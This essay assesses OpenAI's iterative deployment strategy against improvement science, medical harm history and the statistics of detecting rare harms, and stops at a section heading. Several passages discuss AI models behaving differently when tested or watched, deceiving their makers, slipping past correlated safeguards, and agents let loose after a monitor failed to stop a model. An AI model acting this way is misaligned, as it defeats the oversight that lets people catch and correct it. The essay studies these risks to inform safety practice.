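# Iterative deployment as an AI alignment strategy, judged by improvement science

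## What iterative deployment claims and what improvement science studies

In iterative deployment, developers release AI systems in successive versions, observe them in use, and apply what they learn to make the current and next versions safer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has built much of its thinking about safety around this practice. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), ranks iterative deployment among the most important things the company has figured out.

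Medicine has used similar loops for decades. Hospital staff try a change on one ward, see what happens and adjust it, and drug regulators keep monitoring medicines after they reach the market. Researchers have studied these efforts and know something about which harms they catch and which they miss. Much of this research is called improvement science, the study of how to improve services such as hospital care and how to tell whether a change has improved them.

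AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend while keeping to human values. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes it as getting the AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. Alignment is difficult largely because developers train these systems rather than design them part by part, and a system that behaves well in training may behave differently in new situations.

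The case for learning from release starts with the fact that real use produces more new situations than any team of testers could invent. In iterative deployment, a developer releases a system, observes it, traces a problem to its cause, changes the system and releases the new version. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full cycle. The company put a model built for long unsupervised tasks into limited internal use, saw failures that its existing tests had not captured, and paused access. It turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring and then restored limited access. "Release" need not mean release to the public, and some disputes over iterative deployment are really about how wide the first release should be.

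### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, starts from a change in the company's view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI used to picture AGI as a single moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, today's systems would teach little about the one that matters, and developers could only rehearse by treating each system with more caution than its abilities seem to call for. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. It argues that in such a series, the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system", so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

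OpenAI says it releases in this way to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. Only the first of these purposes is about learning. A release could serve the other two even if the developer learned nothing from it, so releasing early and often is not by itself evidence that a company is running a learning loop.

The inference from continuity also requires that failure modes, and not only usefulness, change gradually, so that the faults of one version resemble those of the next. OpenAI acknowledges that insights from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was more doubtful when *Fortune* magazine asked him about the statement. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the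 company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he thought iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. His doubt has since gained weight, as Pachocki expects the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as those of the past three, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development. Even if progress is continuous over a decade, it can include jumps large enough to make last year's lessons a poor guide.

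### The dispute over GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into non sequiturs. OpenAI at first withheld the full model, citing the danger of malicious use. It now presents that decision as an example of its older approach, which used the outsized caution suited to a discontinuous world.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the discussions about the GPT-2 release, rejects this history. Nolan reports his view that the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. By Brundage's account, OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts thanked it for doing so. He wrote that none of this rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. The sequence of events supports him, since OpenAI first gave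 a few news outlets access to a demonstration, then released a partial version and, months later, the full model.

OpenAI seems to have softened its wording slightly. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the passage as calling the caution "disproportionate" and saying that OpenAI "didn't release" the model. The text on the company's site has "outsized" and "initially didn't release", which suggests that someone edited it after publication. Altman now traces iterative deployment back to GPT-2, much as Brundage does, though he also calls the original worry obviously misplaced in retrospect. He is probably right, given how weak the model was, but a harmless outcome after a careful release is limited evidence about what a careless one would have done.

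Brundage's larger complaint is about the burden of proof. He read the passage as treating concerns as alarmist by default, so that the company keeps shipping unless someone brings overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That rule is tolerable for harms that appear within days, but if a harm takes ten years to appear, such evidence cannot exist when the company has to decide.

### How strong is the claim?

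People who defend iterative deployment may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims need very different evidence.

The most modest claim is that release reveals problems that tests miss. One well-documented case is enough to establish this, and the long-running model of 2026 provides one. Medical AI provides others. In *Learning Health Systems provide a glide path to safe landing for AI*, Curcin, Delaney and colleagues point out that an algorithm trained in one hospital often does worse in another, because the patients differ or the staff code their data differently. They add that many systems that excel on past records never make it into routine care.

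A stronger claim is that release is necessary for safety, so that no amount of work beforehand could replace it. A case in which tests missed a fault does not show this, since better tests might have caught it. OpenAI comes close to claiming necessity when it writes that safe AGI "demands engaging with reality" beyond laboratory experiments. But it also says that if the risks of some future model outweigh the benefits, it may test that model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI treats contact with real conditions as necessary, and a developer can get a good deal of that without a public launch.

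OpenAI does not claim that releasing a model, watching it closely and repairing it quickly is enough. Supporting that claim would require showing that this loop catches every kind of serious harm while correction is still possible. OpenAI's 2025 statement pairs assessment after release with assessment before it, and commits the company to running evaluations throughout training. It also borrows the idea of layered defences from aviation and nuclear power, where every layer would have to fail before an accident could happen. OpenAI repeated in July 2026 that testing before release "remain[s] essential", and Altman writes that iterative deployment is not meant as the company's only safety strategy.

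If anything, OpenAI has since put more weight on what happens before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for reaching its goals. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal would require safeguards before each step up in capability.

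So it would be unfair to test OpenAI against the claim that the loop is enough. But a narrower version of that claim deserves testing, because a developer can end up relying on the loop alone for some harms without intending to. Having several layers of protection helps only with harms that more than one layer can catch. A test before release involves a limited number of people for a limited time. It will rarely reveal a harm that takes years to develop, affects one user in a hundred thousand, or shifts a whole population slightly, unless somebody has predicted the harm and designed a study to look for it. For such harms, observation after release is nearly the only layer. OpenAI itself expects failures of this kind from AI, including rising social tension, growing inequality and shifts in dominant values and norms.

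### From the factory to the ward

Improvement science began in manufacturing. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, a physicist working on the quality of telephone equipment for the Bell companies, wanted to know when a change in a factory's output was more than the ordinary variation found in every process. He devised the control chart, which plots a measurement over time with limits drawn above and below the average, usually at three standard deviations. He attributed variation inside the limits to the many small causes always at work, and took a point outside them as a sign of a particular cause worth looking for. In a 1939 book he described specifying, producing and inspecting as a cycle, and compared them to the steps of the scientific method: making a hypothesis, running an experiment and testing the hypothesis.

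W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who edited that book, taught Shewhart's methods to Japanese engineers and managers from 1950. The circle became the plan-do-study-act cycle, or PDSA, after several versions. Others called the third step "check", but Deming insisted on "study" because he wanted people to compare the result with their prediction and learn from the difference, not just confirm that the work was done.

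The version most hospitals know is the Model for Improvement, which Gerald Langley and colleagues set out in *The Improvement Guide* in 1996. Teams first answer three questions: what they are trying to accomplish, how they will know that a change is an improvement, and what change they can make that will result in one. They then use PDSA cycles to test the proposed change on a small scale.

Suppose patients on a ward are ready to go home in the morning but wait until late afternoon for their medicines. Only three in ten have them by noon, and the staff want to raise that to eight in ten within three months. Someone suggests that a pharmacist join the morning round so that the doctor can complete each prescription at the bedside.

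- *Plan.* The team will try this on Tuesday, with one doctor and the five patients due to leave. They predict that four of the five will have their medicines by noon and that the round will take ten minutes longer.
- *Do.* They run the test and note what happens, including anything they did not expect.
- *Study.* Three patients had their medicines by noon. The other two were waiting for blood results. The round took twenty-five minutes longer.
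- *Act.* The team keeps the idea but changes it: the pharmacist will see only patients whose results came back the day before. They will test that on Thursday, with a different doctor.

A careful team would also track a balancing measure, which shows whether improving one thing has made another worse. Here it might be the number of prescribing errors, or of patients who return to hospital within a month. The team can learn a great deal about blood results and the length of a round from five patients on one morning. But if the bedside rush causes one dangerous prescription in every five hundred, and the patient falls ill at home three weeks later, the team will not detect it in this cycle or the next ten. Reviewers and trialists have gathered a good deal of evidence on whether hospitals that use PDSA do improve.

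A ward's cycle ends when the project does, but a learning health system is meant to keep learning permanently and use what it learns across a whole organisation. Foley and Horwitz, in *Learning Health Systems*, trace the idea to the US Institute of Medicine, which in 2001 identified information technology as a foundation for better care. In 2006 the Institute held the meeting that introduced the "learning healthcare system", and it published the meeting's report in 2007. The system it described involves patients, draws knowledge from the data of everyday care as a by-product of treatment, and uses that knowledge in later care. Organisations of very different sizes now use the label, from a network of clinics for children with bowel disease to Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's national programme for monitoring the safety of medical products.

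At its best, such a system yields better evidence than a ward team can. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, set up a unit to run quick randomised tests of its own routines. In its first year the unit randomised more than a dozen, including phone calls after discharge, letters to patients and computer prompts to clinicians. Where randomisation is impractical, Foley and Horwitz suggest near substitutes, such as switching a practice on and off in alternate weeks. They credit the programme's success not only to its statisticians but also to staff's trust that they would keep their jobs if a test found their work ineffective, and to test designers who planned from the start for unintended consequences and downstream effects.

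Foley and Horwitz write that nearly two decades after the Institute of Medicine popularised the learning health system, no country, region or single provider has fully realised it. Curcin and colleagues, who think learning health systems are the right way to bring AI into medicine, concede that maturity varies a great deal and that many institutions have only parts of what the idea requires. Part of the problem is the data. Clinicians write records to treat people, and what they leave out or enter wrongly affects what analysts later conclude.

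### Slow, rare and diffuse harm

Three kinds of harm are especially hard on any loop of this sort.

Slow harm appears long after the exposure that caused it. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked the drug to a vaginal cancer in those women's daughters, who were by then in their teens and early twenties. The time between exposure and harm, here around two decades, is called the latency.

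Harm is rare when it affects a very small share of the people exposed, however severe it is. The antibiotic chloramphenicol destroys the bone marrow, often fatally, in roughly one patient in 25,000 to 40,000, so most doctors who prescribed it would never have seen a case.

Diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people or institutions, often as a small rise in something that already happens. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial that halted its test of combined hormone therapy in 2002, about 38 women in 10,000 developed invasive breast cancer each year on the treatment, against 30 on placebo, which is the background rate of cases that would have occurred anyway. A doctor with 500 such patients would expect three cases every two years without the drug, and the drug would add one more every two and a half years, too small an increase for the doctor to notice.

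The categories overlap. Diethylstilbestrol caused cancer in only about one in a thousand exposed daughters, so the harm was rare as well as slow. Herbst's team still detected it from only eight patients because the disease was almost unknown in women so young. Hormone therapy did more harm in total, but that harm was much harder to detect because breast cancer is common and the cases caused by the therapy looked like any others.

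### Medicine as a comparison

The two fields are worth comparing because both try products on people before anyone fully understands them, and in both a good result under test conditions does not reliably predict a good result in use. Both also act under pressure. A clinician with a sick patient has to choose a treatment quickly on whatever evidence there is, and an AI company faces competitors, paying users and real benefits that delay would hold back. Drug trials require consent and independent review, but hospital improvement projects, which are the closer parallel to iterative deployment, often go ahead without individual consent. Critics sometimes make medicine sound more strictly controlled than this. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounts to "reckless experimenting on the public", which no other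 industry would be allowed to do.

The comparison is weaker in other places. A drug has the same chemistry in a trial as in ordinary use, but an AI system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If it can also tell when someone is watching, this undermines observation as well as testing. Pachocki writes that future systems must hold to human values whether or not they believe that people are supervising them.

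When a medicine makes a patient ill, there is also a fair chance that a clinician will examine them, record a diagnosis and know what they were taking. A chatbot user leaves a transcript, which may be more complete and searchable than most hospital notes, but it ends with the conversation. If bad advice leads to someone losing a job or a marriage months later, no record connects the loss to the conversation.

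Speed helps AI companies test their models, but it makes the late discovery of a harm less useful. A company can divide its users at random between two versions and withdraw the worse one within the day, much faster than NYU Langone can learn from its dozen tests a year. But Curcin and colleagues note that medicines in the United Kingdom stay in use for 37 years on average, compared with a life cycle of 18 months for a medical device, and AI models often have an even shorter one. If a medicine's harm takes ten years to emerge, the medicine is usually still in use, so the discovery protects future patients. An AI model would have been retired long before then, so the discovery would help only to the extent that the models then in use had inherited the fault.

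## The arguments for and against learning from failure

Trial and error can mean discovering harms late, but its defenders argue that if developers had to prove a system harmless before release, they could never release anything new, and nobody would find out how such systems fail. Critics answer that some failures leave no one able to learn from them, and that others do damage without anyone noticing. People had this argument long before chatbots existed, mostly over nuclear power and chemicals.

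### The case for trial and error

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. The accident seemed to refute a recent article by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". Four days later he defended the article in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*.

He wrote that there is no learning without error. Scientists make progress by finding where a theory fails, and voters do so by removing governments that have failed them. The first models of any machine are unreliable, and the people who build and use them find the faults that later models avoid. A rule of "no trials without guarantees against error" would have prevented the development of the steam engine. It would also leave existing faults in place, because people would have fewer mistakes to learn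 from.

Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent harms before they happen, with resilience, the capacity to overcome them afterwards. Anticipation gets expensive because people can imagine endless harms, few of which happen. A society that guards against all of them has less money and skill left for the harm nobody imagined. Precautions can also create new dangers. In the website Contemporary Thinkers' summary of his argument, banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead manufacturers to replace it with one about which people know much less. Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) built these points into a general theory, in which people deliberately take small risks to avoid or soften big dangers.

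The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained why the steps should be small in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). An official who changes a policy slightly can draw on the results of similar past changes, does not have to make predictions beyond what anyone knows, and can often undo a mistake fairly quickly. In the 1940s, the philosopher Karl Popper had also argued for going step by step, because if a reform changes everything at once, nobody can tell which part of it caused which result. He wanted reformers to compare the results they expected with the results they got, which is also what Deming wanted from the "study" step.

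The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used *Searching for Safety* to argue against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans (AEI, 2024). The institute faulted the bill for assuming that a government committee could choose the right safety measures. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

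But Wildavsky accepted some limits on trial and error. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accept that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky says he would still guard against the most likely and most dangerous harms. He would also limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy supply, because a society with several sources of energy can cope when one of them fails.

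AI deployment fits poorly with that preference for variety, because a few companies supply most of the models and one update can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day. A release of that size is closer to one big trial than to the many small ones that Wildavsky and Lindblom had in mind. A developer can make the trial smaller by starting with a few users, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020.

### What the method needs in order to work

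Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, who had worked for Lindblom at Yale, expected trial and error to work poorly for dangerous technologies. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), they name four obstacles. A trial may expose a very large area, or the whole planet, to harm. The damage may be irreversible. Feedback may take decades; the harmful effects of the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to establish. And there may be too many possible sources of harm to monitor, as with the more than 60,000 chemicals American businesses were then using.

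Beekeepers noticed bees dying soon after farmers began using chemical pesticides in the 1870s. Entomologists tested the complaint by netting a tree with bees inside and spraying it as usual, and a large share of the bees died. By the 1890s advisers were telling growers to wait to spray until the trees had finished blossoming. In 1919 Boston's health department began seizing western apples and pears, some with more than twenty times the residue accepted in world trade.

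Even false alarms helped. In 1925 newspapers wrongly blamed an epidemic around Philadelphia on sprayed fruit, but federal inspectors did find apples with very high residues. When the growers refused to clean them, the government seized and destroyed produce for the first time under the 1906 food law.

Morone and Woodhouse conclude that long delays slowed the learning but did not prevent it, and that most Americans of the 1980s were safer from pesticides than people had been a generation or two earlier. They do not think this was good enough, because the harm was substantial and some of it may be permanent. Arsenic from old sprays, for example, was still damaging rice crops in parts of the Mississippi Valley. Pesticides also contained only about 600 of the 60,000 chemicals, so they were much easier to track than chemicals in general.

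Most of the errors that people corrected quickly were easy to see, such as dead bees, scorched leaves and sick factory workers. Damage to the ozone layer was so diffuse that nobody using an aerosol spray could have noticed it. A few scientists warned of it based on theory and computer models, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols before anyone had direct evidence of harm, much sooner than if it had waited for feedback.

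Morone and Woodhouse want regulators to limit the damage an error can do, lean towards caution, test beforehand and decide which risks deserve attention first. Learning from experience supplements these precautions. The best example they found was research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. In the 1970s the US National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment and allowed the others only under containment that made an organism unlikely to escape from the laboratory or establish itself outside. Researchers then simulated worst cases, and officials relaxed the rules step by step as reassuring results came in. Morone and Woodhouse admit that this hazard was unusually easy to contain and test.

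In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave another reason to start small. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, is one example. Morone and Woodhouse report that by the time legislators were discussing its link to cancer in the 1970s, a Senate committee could associate 1 per cent of the American gross national product with the industry. Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are cheap to find and correct.

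Releasing a model early brings both knowledge and dependence sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues that ChatGPT's release mattered mainly because it set off a rush of interest and spending across the industry and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. These effects had little to do with what the model did to its users, so OpenAI could not undo them by correcting the model afterwards.

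### Errors that nobody survives

In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that existential risks cannot be managed by trial and error. He defined these as risks that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Nobody would be able to learn from such a mistake, so waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage would not work. Bostrom wanted people to act before the danger became apparent, and to accept the sacrifices this required.

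Few people dispute the logic. The disagreement is about whether AI can fail in this way, and whether smaller failures would come first and people would learn enough from them to prevent the larger one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think smaller failures would not teach developers enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide the future into the time before AI can kill everyone and the time after. They argue that developers can experiment as much as they like before that point, but the method they choose must then work the first time, in conditions nobody has tried. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but if something breaks in space, they cannot go and fix it.

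In 2022 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, replied to an earlier version of this argument. He agreed that developers may have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but said they can learn something about it before then. Researchers can deliberately train a small model to deceive, keep it in a sealed setting and see which methods catch it, much as the DNA researchers simulated their worst cases. Christiano worried more that nothing forces a company to do this work. Engineers have to redesign a rocket that keeps exploding before they can use it, but a company can build a very capable AI without solving alignment.

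Christiano's reply refutes the claim that experience is useless, but it does not close the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe between a small model in a sealed setting, which has no real chance of taking over, and a powerful one, which might. How much that difference matters depends on how gradually failures change as systems grow, and OpenAI's own argument assumes that they change gradually. Christiano also takes the danger seriously. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026 and wrote that the rapid acceleration in capabilities carries a real risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

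### Failures that nobody sees

The alignment researcher John Wentworth is more worried about failures that go unnoticed. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he grants that people are good at trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argues that if this works for AI, humanity will probably survive, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk should study the cases where it doesn't work. These include a sudden jump in ability and an AI that behaves well to deceive its makers, but most of the essay is about failures that require neither.

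Wentworth begins with problems that training hides. Suppose a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the program fails silently and the customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more common, similarly removes some faults and favours those that the raters overlook. The model does not have to be clever or intend anything for this to happen.

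This objection is especially serious for a company that runs the loop, because each round of correction could make the remaining faults harder to find. But it does not apply equally to every correction. A team that finds and removes the cause of a fault is not doing what the executive did. A team can also keep some of its tests out of training so that good scores on them remain informative. Researchers have since run experiments on training against visible problems, which provide more direct evidence than the analogy.

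Even an honest tester may not know what to ask. Wentworth imagines getting an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. It works, and he shares the plans to give the world clean power, but it never occurs to him to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. The generator will pass every test of how well it produces power. Asking an AI what to look for may not help either, because the tester may be unable to judge the answer. A medieval lord who watches an enemy mix dung, coal and brimstone might hear from one adviser that the powder will explode and from another that the ceremony lets people see from afar. He cannot easily tell which adviser is right.

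Wide release can reveal some failures that the developer missed, because millions of users will ask questions that the developer did not. But if a user finds a dangerous failure, the developer may be among the last to hear about it.

Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people's brains. He argues that only a large-scale test lasting decades would have shown the problem. But doctors already knew that lead was a poison, and in 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died from exposure to the additive. The next year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the harm to the public would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before people recognised the danger.

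Henderson could not prove that the small amounts of lead in exhaust were hurting ordinary people. Proof was hard to get later, too, because almost everyone was breathing the lead and researchers had few unexposed people to compare them with. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Someone may correctly foresee a slow harm and still lose the argument if the rules require proof from experience.

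Wentworth's most fundamental objection, taken from an essay by Christiano, concerns goals that nobody can measure. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which one works, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote has no such result to check. If developers improve AI by what they can measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, they will get more of what they measure, which may diverge from what people wanted. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

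In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) asks whether all this makes failure certain. He imagines developers who start with Yunna, an AI about as capable as a team of a thousand very clever people and imperfectly trained to accept correction. The developers control how many copies run, read its reasoning in ordinary language, set traps for it and employ the most paranoid security staff they can find. He asks whether they could improve it step by step until it reliably accepted correction.

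Harms thinks they would probably fail. He gives a jump in capability a 25 per cent chance of ruining the project, deception a 50 per cent chance, and confusion about the goal a 70 per cent chance. If these are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. He says the inputs are guesses, and the result also depends heavily on independence. If careful teams tend to avoid all three failures and careless teams tend to suffer all three, the chance of success could be as high as 30 per cent. Failure is not certain at either figure, but both are terrible odds for a project that might kill everyone. Harms calls an attempt to build a superintelligence this way reckless.

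Wentworth answered in the comments that training directly shapes what an AI says and does, but not how it thinks. An AI that wins approval by appearing to search its own mind for bad motives may learn only to keep up the appearance. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A pupil may cheat or memorise tricks, but each harder test passed with the teacher out of the room is still some evidence of understanding. Wentworth replied that people who rely on such indirect evidence are usually not measuring what they think they are. In his view, fields make progress when enough of the people who use the results can recognise bad ones, and otherwise they mostly stall or only appear to progress. Hospitals have spent decades trying to improve things they can measure only indirectly, so their record is a fair test of that claim.

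### Robinson's resignation and OpenAI's reply

In October 2026 David Robinson left OpenAI and attacked its reliance on iterative deployment in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its preparedness framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

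Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) and 华尔街见闻 both report Robinson's objection that iterative deployment guarantees failures from time to time, and that their scale grows as the systems become more capable. Total harm is the number of failures multiplied by the average harm per failure. If the average harm doubles every year, developers have to more than halve the number of failures every year for the total to fall.

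Robinson doubts that OpenAI is learning fast enough. He points to an incident in the summer of 2026, when the company accidentally let loose a group of AI agents. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, but the safeguards soon failed again. According to 华尔街见闻, a monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and someone ended the training run manually two and a half hours later.

A safety staffer who quit OpenAI wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. He wrote that AI companies do not know how to do this, "but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

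An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. These claims have some support, since Constantin reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. But apart from the monitoring, these precautions mostly come before release, and Robinson was asking for more of that kind.

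Nuclear safety has also depended more on learning from failure than his contrast suggests. According to Morone and Woodhouse, regulators never relied on ordinary trial and error for reactors. They assumed that people would make errors and required designs that could withstand them, with wide margins, duplicate systems and, in the early reactors, a building meant to contain the worst credible accident. But they also kept changing the rules after mishaps, and after Three Mile Island they added rules on operator training, control panels and emergency procedures. They could learn from that accident without great harm to the public because the average dose to people living within fifty miles was less than 1 per cent of what they receive from natural sources each year.

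Backup safeguards may protect less well against AI. If four safeguards each stop nine attempts in ten and fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets through. Mowshowitz points out that the skills an AI needs to get around one of OpenAI's safeguards would mostly get it around the others. In the extreme case, where any attempt that gets past one safeguard gets past all four, one attempt in ten gets through, the same as with a single safeguard.

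Mowshowitz still supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions. He thinks OpenAI's case assumes that AI will remain a tool people direct, that the economy will work much as it does now, and that progress will bring no abrupt changes. OpenAI states only the last of these openly. Mowshowitz doubts all three, and thinks several past models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, were plausibly abrupt changes already. He concludes that iterative deployment works only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. That requires them to decide beforehand which observations would make them stop, since a company that has just launched a popular product has a strong incentive to interpret the evidence in its own favor.

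### Four questions for the evidence

Wildavsky and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to. Wildavsky makes an exception for errors nobody could recover from, and Bostrom's objection applies only to those. For any particular harm, most of the dispute depends on four questions, and iterative deployment works only if the answer to all four is yes.

A harm is visible if it would change something that the developer or anyone else records. Investigators can test this by planting known faults in a system and counting how many the monitoring finds. They can also review harms that are now well established to find out who noticed them first, and how.

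To trace a harm to a release, an investigator has to distinguish it from what would have happened anyway. That is easier when the harm is very unusual, as it was with diethylstilbestrol. Tracing a small rise in a common problem requires comparing users with non-users, who are hard to find if nearly everyone uses the system.

The longer a harm takes to correct, the more people start using the system and are exposed to it. The delay is the harm's latency (the time between exposure and the harm appearing), plus the time people need to detect it, plus the time the developer needs to correct it. Suppose 100 million people a year start using a system that harms one user in a thousand. If each of the three stages takes two weeks, about 11,500 of the people exposed during the delay will be harmed. If the latency is two years, detection takes another year and correction takes six months, the number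 is 350,000. Records of past harms can provide real figures for each stage.

*Can people recover from it?* The harm may stop when the developer withdraws the system, or it may continue, as it did in the soil of the sprayed orchards. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one it has published for anyone to download. Records of past withdrawals show how long various harms lasted afterwards. No such record can exist for human extinction, so any evidence about that has to come from smaller failures and from theory.

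## The statistics of what a cycle can detect

Whether a developer can see a harm and trace it to a release depends partly on how rare, diffuse or slow the harm is. Statisticians can calculate the limits beyond which observers are likely to miss it, and the calculations are the same for a surgical ward and a chatbot.

### Rare harm and the rule of three

Suppose a team watches n people use a system and none of them comes to harm. If each person runs the same risk p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that could still plausibly have produced that record, the team sets the chance at 5 per cent and solves for p:

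(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Doctors call this the rule of three, and it goes back to a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 people without harm, the team can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. By the same rule, the team has to watch about 300,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 100,000.

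Surgeons have often overlooked this. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No patient in any of the series had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, that record was compatible with a true risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

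A single case is also easy to dismiss as bad luck. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least three, the team needs about 630,000 people. If only one harmed person in ten reports it, the number needed to see even one case rises from 300,000 to three million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long, before accepting that a study found none.

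The same calculations apply to the tests that AI developers run before release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works them out for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model gives harmful answers once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000. If the model gets through all 520 without a harmful answer, that person should be only 56 per cent confident of the lower rate. If the two rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result should make them 93 per cent confident of the lower one. Kaur concludes that current tests are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

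Testers can do much better than this if they know what they are looking for. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled attack brings out harmful behaviour 90 per cent of the time in a dangerous model and 10 per cent of the time in an acceptable one. If that attack fails once, the result is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts when testing for a one-in-a-thousand harm.

Developers can also extrapolate from test sets, which contain hundreds or thousands of queries, to deployment, where models answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates, for each test query, how often the model would give a harmful answer if asked repeatedly. It then predicts how the highest of these rates should grow as the number of queries grows. Its forecasts of the risk of misuse in 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a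 factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. But the method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries, and someone has to name the behaviour in advance.

Testers can at least estimate how often they will see kinds of failure that nobody has named. Using a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, they divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 30 kinds have each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, roughly 1 per cent of later sessions will show a kind that nobody has seen before. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this figure that remains valid however often the testers check it. Like the other methods, it covers only failures that someone can recognise in the record of a session.

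### Diffuse harm and the size of a comparison

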